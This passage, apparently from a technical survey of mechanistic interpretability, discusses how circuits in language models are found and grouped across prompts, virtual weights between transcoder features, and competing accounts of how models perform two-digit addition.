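The circuit from the mixed prompts works on both tasks, but it is mostly a combination of two mechanisms. It shares 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, and 28% with both. A circuit's high faithfulness on a dataset is therefore no evidence that the model uses a single mechanism on that dataset.

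Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did.

The 86 pairs are hard to interpret because one circuit may contain the other's mechanism and something more, or the two may just overlap. The seven pairs with no transfer are better evidence of separate mechanisms. The totals depend heavily on entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. All nine pairs for a task that involves continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions, so some tasks may well have one circuit, at least over the variants tested.

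Structural overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard similarity between the circuits' edges was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that did not transfer.

### Grouping prompts before finding circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) sorted prompts before looking for circuits. They collected passages on which the small model Pythia-70M confidently predicted the next token, clustered them by the model's internal activity or gradients, and then found a circuit of SAE features for each cluster. This gave them thousands of circuits for behaviors that nobody had specified in advance.

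Some of these clusters still contained several mechanisms. In one cluster, the model always predicted "to" before a verb, but the circuit had one pathway for phrases like "They were excited to" and another for phrases like "They asked us to". In a cluster of number sequences, features that count upward in general worked alongside features that recognize a particular number from earlier in the text.

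Human categories can also be too narrow. Marks and colleagues studied how the model matches a verb to its subject when other words come between them. The circuit for sentences with an intervening relative clause shared more than 85% of its features with the circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase, although a grammarian would classify the two constructions separately.

Rai and colleagues cluster prompts by their edge scores. For each prompt, they keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, compress this set to 20 numbers, and apply k-means. They tested the method on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer. Between 87% and 100% of the prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. Circuits from different clusters worked on different variants clearly in four of the seven pairs and less clearly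 in a fifth. Random groups produced this split in two of the seven.

On the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. The method seems to detect large differences in mechanism but not subtle ones.

### How ACC++ compares prompts

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) sorts prompts by the signals that attention heads receive. Its method, ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication), traces why each head attended where it did, which a standard attribution graph omits. ACC++ works on the original model and needs no transcoders.

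How strongly a head attends from a destination token *d* to a source token *s* depends on the score

$$A'_{ds} = \mathbf{x}_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,\mathbf{x}_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(\mathbf{x}_d^{\top}\mathbf{u}_k)(\mathbf{v}_k^{\top}\mathbf{x}_s)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_d$ and $\mathbf{x}_s$ are the residual streams at the two tokens and Ω is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. The sum on the right is the singular value decomposition of Ω, which splits the matrix into pairs of directions with strengths $\sigma_k$. Each pair works like a communication channel. Earlier components can influence the head's attention by writing along $\mathbf{u}_k$ at the destination or along $\mathbf{v}_k$ at the source. A signal is what one component writes along one of these directions.

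The procedure for sorting prompts has five steps:

1. Trace a circuit for each prompt. ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the right answer's logit. For each attention head among them, it ranks the incoming signals by their effect on the head's attention, then removes them from the top until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges into that head. ACC++ then repeats this for the heads that sent them.
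2. Write each circuit as a set of edges with their signal directions, for example "head P to head S along direction 1".
3. Compute the Jaccard distance between every two sets.
4. Cluster the prompts by repeatedly merging the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. This is called average linkage.
5. Represent each family by its most central circuit, which is the one with the smallest average distance to the others.

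A representative chosen this way comes from a real prompt, so unlike the union of several graphs, it can't contain a path that the model never used.

The Jaccard distance between two sets *A* and *B* is

$$d(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here are two made-up circuits with four edges each:

- Prompt 1: P→Q along direction 4, P→S along 1, Q→S along 2, R→S along 3
- Prompt 2: P→R along direction 6, P→S along 1, Q→S along 9, R→S along 3

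The circuits have two items in common, P→S along 1 and R→S along 3. Together they contain six different items, so the distance is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. The result changes if the researcher ignores the directions, or looks only at which components are present:

| Unit compared | Shared | In either circuit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Edges | 3 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Edges with signal directions | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |

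The sets leave out token positions and the strength and sign of each signal. If a component pushes a head's attention up on one prompt and down on another through the same channel, the two signals count as a match. ACC++ also does not trace what caused an MLP to send a signal, though it records that the MLP sent it.

### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

Franco and colleagues applied this procedure to the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where the model has to predict the name that has occurred only once. If A is the right answer and B is the repeated name, the names in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary" follow the order ABBA. Swapping the two names in the opening clause gives BABA. The researchers wrote 100 sentences for each of 15 wordings in each order, or 3,000 in total. They traced the sentences that each model completed correctly.

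The families differed from model to model, so a grouping found in one model may not apply to another. GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly by name order into an ABBA family and a BABA family, with no clear divisions by wording within them. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller families based on wording, with little sign of a split by name order. Gemma-2-2B's circuits tended to separate by name order, but several clusters mixed name orders and wordings.

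The separation was weakest when the researchers compared only components, stronger with edges, and strongest with both edges and signal directions.

One reason is that the two GPT-2 families use some of the same heads in different ways. Head (9,9), which is head 9 in layer 9, copies the answer to the end of the sentence in both. Franco and colleagues summed the signals this head receives in each family's representative circuit, then compared the sums between families. The cosine similarity was negative for signals at the destination token and close to zero for signals at the source token.

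The BABA representative is the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", which leads head (9,9) to attend to "Kelly". In an ABBA sentence, the answer is the first name, so this signal would point to the wrong one. Head (9,9) instead receives more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

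These descriptions are tentative. In an automated test on GPT-2, 63% of the signals had a description that distinguished relevant text from random text better than chance. The comparison also uses only one representative from each family.

Other parts of the two representatives are more alike than their Jaccard distance implies. Head (5,9) receives almost the same signals in both. The signals that head (3,2) receives in the BABA circuit closely match those that head (4,7) receives in the ABBA circuit. The Jaccard distance counts these two heads as a complete mismatch, but they may serve the same function, which would make them a case of functional recurrence.

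Pythia's families can be even more alike. One wording has two people "working at the store" and another has them "commuting to the station". The representative circuits mostly use the same heads with the same signals. One difference is that head (4,5) has an additional role in the second sentence, perhaps because that sentence contains the word "to" twice. Two families can therefore differ by only a small adjustment to one mechanism. To find out whether they have different mechanisms, a researcher would also need interventions, such as testing each family's circuit on the other family's prompts.

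### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues also wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In the multilingual model mGPT, most of the same heads and MLPs were active in all four languages. When they compared edges with signal directions, the prompts separated first by name order and then, within each order, by language, so the signals are partly shared and partly specific to a language. Gemma-2-2B's circuits grouped by language but not by name order.

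Spanish and Portuguese prompts mixed more than the others did, which suggests that related languages have more similar circuits. To test this, the researchers matched prompts with the same wording and name order in two languages and averaged their circuit distances. They compared the averages with the distances between languages in URIEL+, a database of linguistic properties:

| Model | Correlation with syntactic distance | Correlation with genetic distance |
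|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Genetic distance here means distance in the family tree of languages. For Gemma, four other measures, including geographic and phonological distance, did not correlate significantly with circuit distance.

Four languages make only six pairs, and each language appears in three of them, so the six data points are not independent. English is also the only non-Romance language of the four, so the correlations could reflect little more than a contrast between English and the rest. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive. Testing more language families would show whether the pattern holds.

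### How the cut height decides the number of families

Average linkage produces a tree of merges. The height of each merge is the average distance between the two groups it joins. A researcher gets families by cutting the tree at a chosen height and keeping the groups formed below it.

Suppose prompts 1 and 2 are 0.3 apart, prompts 3 and 4 are 0.4 apart, and the average distance between these two pairs is 0.7. The tree then has merges at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7:

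| Cut height | Number of families |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 3 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 2 |
| Above 0.7 | 1 |

Two families would be a reasonable choice here because the last two merges are 0.3 apart, while the first two are only 0.1 apart. In GPT-2, the division by name order is at the top of the tree, so it does not depend on a precise cut. Pythia's families are smaller and more numerous, and a higher or lower cut would probably merge or split some of them. A count of a model's circuits for a task means little without the cut height and the unit compared.

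Automatic rules do not remove the need to choose the number of clusters. Rai and colleagues used the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in unstructured data. On a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2, it gave seven clusters. Each contained prompts from only one task, but two consisted of the same IOI variant, which has letters in place of names. On smaller mixtures of variants within one task, the gap statistic split the data too finely. The researchers then set the number of clusters to the number of variants they had written, which isn't possible when the variants are unknown.

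Clustering returns groups even when the prompts don't fall into distinct families. The random groups that Rai and colleagues used are a useful control because they show how much structure comes from splitting the data alone. If the circuits from two proposed families work as well on each other's prompts as on their own, there is little reason to keep the families separate.

### Several circuits behind one feature

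Sorting can also start from a single feature. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces CircuitLens, which groups the inputs that activate one transcoder feature by what caused the activation.

The researchers sample 100 inputs from across the feature's full activation range. For each input, they list the earlier features and attention heads that contributed strongly, along with how far back in the text each head attended. They drop any contributor that appears on too few inputs. They then compute Jaccard similarities between the lists and apply DBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups and leaves out isolated inputs. DBSCAN does not need the number of clusters in advance, but its settings affect how many it finds.

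These are the average numbers of clusters per feature in four layers of Gemma-2-2B:

| Layer | Clusters per feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 2.95 |

The low figure for layer 0 is expected because its features have no earlier features to receive input from. In layer 7, several different circuits seem to activate a typical feature. Two prompts can therefore share a feature without sharing the edges that lead to it. This matters for any method that matches graphs by their features, because different routes may lead to a node that looks the same in both graphs.

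Some of the clusters may be fragments of one mechanism. For example, feature 619 in layer 12 has several clusters of inputs with no obvious common theme. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues kept only the words that contributed through attention, they found that, in general, the feature responds to things that the text has already mentioned or marks with words such as "the", "this" or "former". They note that different settings could reduce such fragmentation.

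### A shared core or many circuits

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* that graphs from different prompts vary at the edges but share a core of features. This seems to conflict with sorting prompts into separate families.

Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, changes what an attribution graph explains. Instead of an output token, the target is the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in the residual stream. The score is

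$$S = \boldsymbol{\theta}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

where **x** is the residual stream and **θ** is the probe's direction for the concept. The graph then shows which features made the concept detectable on a given prompt, even if the model never expresses it in its output. The four concepts were toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

For each concept, Palit and colleagues took the features that best predicted the probe's score and counted how often they appeared in the graphs of 100 prompts. These features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The result was strongest for toxicity and sentiment and weaker for reasoning.

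How the researchers chose the features favors this result. A feature that is active on only one or two prompts can hardly predict scores over a large set, so good predictors tend to be frequent. A high ratio also does not mean that a feature is always present. If a random feature appears in 3% of graphs, one that is 20 times as frequent appears in 60%, and one 6 times as frequent appears in only 18%.

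Individual features fit this looser idea of a core. One toxicity feature, which responds to insults about mental capacity, appeared on about half of the prompts. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was about equally active on positive and negative text, so it probably detects the kind of text rather than the sentiment. A feature for comparisons such as "formal or casual" is better evidence for a shared part with a specific role, because it appeared on 71 reasoning prompts and on none of the prompts that needed only simple recall.

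Much of the apparent conflict with the IOI families comes from using different measures. Suppose each of 100 graphs has 100 features, of which 10 occur in every graph and 90 occur in no other graph. Any two graphs share 10 of 190 features, so their Jaccard distance is 0.95. Counting recurring features would still find the 10 that occur in every graph, so a stable core is compatible with large distances between graphs.

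The results are also compatible if both studies use the same unit. Franco and colleagues also found that families shared many whole components, including head (9,9) in both GPT-2 families. They found distinct families when they compared signals and their directions. Palit and colleagues checked whether features were present, not whether they received the same inputs or had the same effects. CircuitLens suggests that the inputs often differ.

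The disagreement would remain if the shared core were supposed to be the whole mechanism. Palit and colleagues intervened on all the features that were in a prompt's concept graph but not in its output graph. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing these features lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and left the next token unchanged. This supports the graphs as a whole but does not test the core separately from the rest. Parts that recur on many prompts can also be unnecessary. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removing the neurons that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy on that task unchanged.

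A shared core may also have little to do with the task. In the same study, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Large components can therefore recur on every prompt simply because nearly every task depends on them.

### Several sufficient circuits for the same prompts

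In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) claim instead that a model can have many circuits for the same prompts. They searched GPT-2 for small sets of edges that can perform a task with all other edges set to zero, and penalized each search for reusing edges from earlier ones. Two such sets for IOI had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With either set, the model chose the right name over the wrong one on every prompt, yet the sets shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either set. Over 20 searches, the sets had an average accuracy of 99.6% and only 11 edges in common.

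Chen and colleagues conclude that the alternatives are all present during normal operation, but their own control makes this less certain. When they removed the smaller set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the other set's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to that set, or other parts of the model interfere with it. A set of edges that can do the task alone may not be what the model relies on when all its edges are active.

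The study also shows that pooling prompts can make a few edges look like a core that every circuit needs. A path of just three edges chose the right IOI name 86.7% of the time, and when the researchers banned these edges, their searches on the pooled prompts found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when they searched for ABBA and BABA circuits separately, they found sparse circuits that worked well without the path.

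Two circuits may differ for reasons unrelated to the prompts, which complicates sorting prompts by circuit distance. Chen and colleagues found that one gradient-based method returned different circuits when they changed only the names in the IOI sentences. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, two attribution methods gave circuits for the same task with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while circuits from one of those methods for different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. Before interpreting the distance between two prompts, a researcher should measure how far apart the same method places prompts that differ only in their names.

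## Virtual weights as connections that do not depend on the input

When researchers trace circuits from prompts, the results depend on the prompts they choose. The weights of a model and its transcoder are the same on every input, so some researchers read connections directly from the weights. The simplest such connection is the virtual weight between two transcoder features.

### From a decoder to an encoder

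Suppose a source feature *s* in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at layer $\ell_s$, and a target feature *t* reads at a later layer $\ell_t$. When *s* has activation $a_s$, it adds $a_s$ times a decoder vector to the stream at layer $\ell_s$ and at every later layer. By the time *t* reads the stream, it contains $a_s$ times the sum of the decoder vectors written before layer $\ell_t$'s own MLP output. The target computes the inner product of the stream with its encoder vector, so the source's share of its input is $a_s V_{st}$, where

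$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \mathbf{d}_s^{\,\ell},\ \mathbf{e}_t \Big\rangle$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the target's encoder vector. With an ordinary transcoder, the sum has only one term.

For example, suppose a residual stream has two dimensions, with a source in layer 1 and a target in layer 3. The source writes (1, 0.5) at layer 1, (0.5, 0.5) at layer 2 and (−2, 1) at layer 3. The target reads the stream before the third vector is added, so only the first two count, and they sum to (1.5, 1). If the target's encoder vector is (2, −1), the virtual weight is 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 2. The source contributes 6 on a prompt where its activation is 3, and 1 on a prompt where its activation is 0.5.

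If the target reads the stream after normalization, the normalization also divides the contribution by a number that depends on the prompt. That number is the same for all of the target's inputs, so the activations and the virtual weights still determine the relative sizes of those inputs.

An edge in an attribution graph can also include routes through attention heads. For two features at the same token position, Ameisen and colleagues split the edge into two parts:

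$$A_{s \to t} = a_s V_{st} + (\text{contribution through attention heads})$$

Two features at different positions have no direct connection through the residual stream, so the edge between them runs entirely through attention.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, introduced this factorization for transcoder features to avoid a problem with SAEs. The path from one SAE feature to a later one runs through MLP neurons, whose response changes with the input. An experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames do the same or whether the Polish feature has this effect on other prompts. Replacing the MLP with a transcoder leaves only an activation and a fixed inner product.

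The same calculation works between a feature and the vocabulary. The inner product of a feature's encoder vector with each token's embedding shows which tokens would directly activate the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Eastern European surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn this way by trying to identify features without reading any text that activated them. One feature in layer 8 received input from earlier features for semicolons, years, opening parentheses and surnames. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations, and the hidden examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The researchers also used activations and attention on the hidden prompts to decide which connections to follow, so the test did not rely on weights alone.

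### Adding 36 and 59

The most detailed use of virtual weights so far is a study of two-digit addition by Ameisen and colleagues. They began with an attribution graph for one prompt, "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with "95".

Each feature has an operand plot, a 100 by 100 grid that shows how active the feature is at the "=" token for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The plot describes the feature completely on this set of prompts. A feature for "the first number is 36" appears as a stripe parallel to one axis, a feature that depends only on the sum appears as a diagonal stripe, and one that depends on the last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

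The graph has three kinds of feature between the numbers and the answer:

- Operand features respond to a property of one number, such as "ends in 6", "is 59" or "is about 30".
- Lookup-table features respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9.
- Sum features respond to a property of the result, such as "ends in 5" or "is about 92".

These features form parallel paths. In the path that computes the last digit, "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate the lookup feature "_6 + _9", which activates "sum ends in 5". Other paths estimate the size of the sum with low or moderate precision. Together, the estimate and the last digit determine the sum, 95.

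Interventions in the original model mostly agreed with this account. When the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the "_6 + _9" and "sum ends in 5" features weakened, "sum is about 92" hardly changed, and Haiku answered 98. Keeping the tens digit and taking the last digit from 9 + 9 would also give 98, but the match may be a coincidence, because the same reasoning predicts 92 when "ends in 9" is suppressed, and Haiku answered 91. Suppressing the rough-size features of the two numbers affected the estimate but not the last-digit path.

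### Why addition needs a lookup step

The lookup features are there because, as the earlier "sum is 5" example showed, a feature that adds up separate contributions from two numbers cannot detect that sum in a single step. The argument holds for any four numbers. If *g*(*x*, *y*) is the feature's total input minus its threshold, then

$$g(x, y) + g(z, w) = g(x, w) + g(z, y)$$

because both sides contain the same contributions. A feature that is active on *x* + *y* and on *z* + *w* must therefore also be active on *x* + *w* or *z* + *y*. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. In an operand plot, the four sums are the corners of a rectangle, and a feature that is active at two opposite corners must be active at a third.

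The constraint also rules out computing a rough sum in one step. A feature for "about 92" should be active on 40 + 52 and on 52 + 40, but it would then also have to be active on 40 + 40 = 80 or on 52 + 52 = 104. A feature for "at least 90" satisfies the constraint because it only requires adding the two numbers and comparing the sum with a threshold.

Lookup features avoid the constraint by dividing the work into two steps. If "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" each contribute 1 to the "_6 + _9" feature, and that feature has a threshold of 1.5, it is active only when both are present. There are ten ordered pairs of last digits whose sum ends in 5, from 0 + 5 to 9 + 6, and only one can occur in a given problem. A "sum ends in 5" feature can therefore take an input of 1 from each of ten lookup features and use a threshold of 0.5.

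### The same wiring over 10,000 sums

To go beyond 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They kept the features active on at least 10 of these sums and examined the virtual weights among them. In their smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these problems. Those features form about 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion for a dictionary of 10 million features.

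The cutoff of 10 removes features that recognize one particular problem. A "_6 + _9" feature easily passes, because 100 problems have a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. A feature for one exact sum passes only if that sum is from 9 to 189, since fewer than ten problems produce any given sum outside that range.

Most of the remaining connections made sense when the researchers compared the operand plots at their two ends. Operand features feed lookup features, and lookup features feed sum features, as in the graph for 36 + 59. There are also shortcuts, such as the "_6 + _9" feature directly promoting output numbers that end in 5 as well as activating the sum feature. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "graph of heuristics", extending earlier work by Nikankin and others, who had found a "bag of heuristics"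 in the neurons of other models.

The wiring diagram is much better evidence for a general circuit than a single attribution graph, because the same fixed connections link the features on any sum that activates them. However, the diagram covers 10,000 problems, while the interventions were done only on 36 + 59. Virtual weights show that one feature can influence another, but an intervention is needed to measure how much the answer to a particular sum depends on that influence.

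Some of the features are also active outside explicit arithmetic. In their study of Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found the "_6 + _9" feature active when the model worked out the year of a citation or filled in a value in a spreadsheet. The model therefore seems to reuse the lookup step, although the features that lead to it may differ in these contexts.

### Why addition is a favorable case

Few other tasks allow this kind of analysis. A researcher can list every two-digit addition problem and measure each feature on all of them, which is impossible for requests for advice or sentences about cities. The "calc:" format also keeps the wording constant. Once attention has copied information about both numbers to the "=" token, the remaining steps can take place at that position, where virtual weights describe the direct connections.

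Complete operand plots matter because they can reveal mislabeled features. When Ameisen and colleagues labeled features from ordinary text examples, they made many mistakes, such as taking the "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because a 5 often followed in the examples. A diagram with this error would show the right connection but the wrong mechanism, because it would omit the lookup step. For a vaguer subject, such as the many features involved in refusing a request, no grid exists to reveal such a mistake.

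Some virtual weights make sense, such as those in Haiku that connect features for many specific kinds of harm to features for harmful requests in general. But Ameisen and colleagues mostly found connections across the whole dictionary hard to understand. One reason is interference, in which many large virtual weights link features that are never active together, so these weights don't affect the model's behavior.

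### When a wiring diagram misses the geometry

A diagram could have correct weights and sensible labels and still leave out the model's algorithm. This may happen with addition, because transcoders can break up a geometric representation of numbers, as Lindsey and colleagues noted in their multi-laboratory review. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes the same task without lookup tables.

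Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the residual stream for a number *a* is close to

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

with periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C* places these nine values in the model's much larger residual stream. The formula puts each number on four circles at once, plus a line. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 17, which is at position 1 on the circle for period 2, position 2 on the circle for 5, position 7 on the circle for 10, and position 17 on the circle for 100.

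On a circle, addition is a rotation. With a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, the same direction as 180, where 5 is. This rule covers all 100 combinations of last digits, whereas a lookup table needs a separate entry for each and doesn't show that the entries follow from a single rule.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its activity for one number with the nine-value fit. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the true activity. A general-purpose compression of similar size (principal component analysis) reached 6.13, and a polynomial fit reached 3.09. They also found that attention heads move the two helices to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

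They could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices, but they suspect that the MLPs use identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. The helix also did worse than the general-purpose compression on some other tasks, including integer division, so the representations of numbers probably have additional structure.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, have since located much of the combining step in Llama-3.1-8B. They used fixed output weights to select the layer-18 MLP neurons that write strongly into the part of the residual stream that carries the sum. Only 28 neurons qualified, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86%.

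The 28 neurons form separate groups for the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum on its own circle. Llama also uses these neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the relevant activity from such a question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large.

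This mechanism recurs across several tasks, and most of the evidence for it would be hard to see in a list of lookup features. The study also shows that geometry can be misleading. Llama represents months on a circle of 12, which suggests that it answers by rotating around that circle, but Feucht and colleagues could not find this circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the month and the offset. They also needed ten times the natural strength to steer the answer along the circles, which is why Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

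A difference in architecture may explain part of the disagreement between lookup tables and circles. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream, after applying a smooth nonlinear function called SiLU to one of them. Such a neuron does not have to obey the parallelogram constraint. Suppose the first reading is 1 when the first number is 1 and −1 when it is 2, and the second reading is 1 when the second number is 4 and −1 when it is 3:

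| Sum | First reading after SiLU | Second reading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 4 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 + 3 | −0.27 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 1 + 3 | 0.73 | −1 | −0.73 |
| 2 + 4 | −0.27 | 1 | −0.27 |

The output is positive for both sums that equal 5 and negative for the other two. No single transcoder feature can do this, so a transcoder would need several features to imitate this neuron, and some of them might look like lookup entries. On the calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading for each input, but on plain addition all of them mix the two numbers.

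Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as complementary. Their precise and imprecise paths resemble the small and large circles, and some of their features have operand plots similar to those of the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. They concede that some roughly periodic features could be artifacts of a periodic representation. Other important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit the circle description. The accounts also come from different models, so a fair comparison would require training transcoders on Llama and checking what happens to the 28 neurons' computation. Until then, the addition diagram is best read as describing the replacement model in general, and Haiku only where interventions support it.

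### Describing features from weights alone

Virtual weights can also help to explain individual features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues, whose CircuitLens method groups the inputs of a feature by their causes, also developed WeightLens, which describes a feature without a text dataset or a language model to write the description. It works through the layers from first to last, in three steps:

1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token, and keep tokens with unusually high values as candidates. Do the same with the decoder vector and the output vocabulary to find tokens the feature promotes.
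2. Compute the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers, keep the unusually strong ones, and add the tokens that describe those features to the list of candidates.
3. Run the model on the candidates and discard any token that does not activate the feature.

A weight is "unusually strong" if it is more than three standard deviations from the mean. This alone is a weak filter, because if the weights followed a normal distribution, about 22 out of 16,384 would exceed the mean by that much through chance. The method therefore needs its third step, which runs the model to confirm the description proposed from the weights.

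WeightLens produced a confirmed description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Compared with descriptions based on the texts that activate a feature most, its descriptions generally did as well or better on clarity, which measures whether another model can use the description to write text that activates the feature. They did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature stays inactive on unrelated text. This is probably because a list of tokens leaves out the context that some features also require.

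The method's main limitation is that it struggles with features that depend on context. In Gemma, it worked least well in layer 12, where most features respond to very specific patterns and few respond reliably to a single token. It worked somewhat better in later layers, where features often link a word to its usual continuation, such as "apologize" to "for". Features without a confirmed weight-based description also tended to have poor text-based descriptions, so some may be hard to describe with any current method.

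### Fixed weights through attention heads

A feature that depends on context needs information from other positions, and only attention can bring it. This is the largest gap in the virtual weights described so far. An attention head also has fixed weights. If a head applies the matrix $O_hV_h$ to the information it moves, the connection from *s* to *t* through that head has the strength

$$V_{st}^{h} = \mathbf{e}_t^{\top} O_hV_h\, \mathbf{d}_s$$

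where $\mathbf{d}_s$ is the sum of what the source has written before the head reads. The contribution on a prompt is $a_s\,\alpha_h\,V_{st}^{h}$, where $\alpha_h$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's position.

Suppose a head's matrix turns (*x*, *y*) into (*y*, −*x*), and the source has written (1, 0.5). The head delivers (0.5, −1), and the inner product with the encoder vector (2, −1) is again 2. With a source activation of 3, the contribution is 5.4 if the attention weight is 0.9 and 0.3 if it is 0.05. The connection is the same in both cases, but it has little effect unless the head attends strongly to the source.

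Fixed weights through a head can be informative when a researcher already knows which head to examine. Dunefsky and colleagues used them to study how a model completes the year in "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". They knew that head 1 in layer 9 moves the first year to the end of the sentence, so they computed the connections through this head from early features to the important features in layer 10. Two-digit numbers were among the tokens most strongly associated with the top connections, although they make up only 100 of more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

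Without such knowledge, the number of possible routes grows very quickly with the number of layers. Gemma-2-2B has eight attention heads in each layer, so information can pass a layer in nine ways, counting the residual stream. Over five layers, this gives 59,049 routes between two features. Even a complete list of their weights would not show which routes the model uses, because that depends on where each head attends.

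### What query-key attribution adds

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain where a head attends by splitting its attention score into pairs of features. The score compares a query position, which receives information, with a key position, which supplies it. If the residual streams at these positions are sums of feature vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$, the score is

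$$\mathbf{x}_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (\mathbf{v}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{v}_j) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

The expression in parentheses is the counterpart of a virtual weight. In a basic attention layer it is the same on every input, but in models with rotary position embeddings it also depends on the distance between the positions. It describes a condition for moving information, because the head attends more strongly when feature *i* is active at one position and feature *j* at the other. If 100 features are active at each position, one head has 10,000 of these terms, one for each pair of features.

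In Haiku, this method revealed a mechanism that recurs with different features. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of certain "concordance heads" and lowers those of "discordance heads", while the pair "red" and "banana" does the reverse. When they replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" feature in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

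The same heads appear to check whether 18 + 5 = 23 is correct. Haiku seems to recognize that 23 belongs to a sequence that rises in steps of 5, and the researchers saw no clear evidence that it calculates the sum. Haiku may therefore verify sums with a different circuit from the one it uses for "calc: *a*+*b*=".

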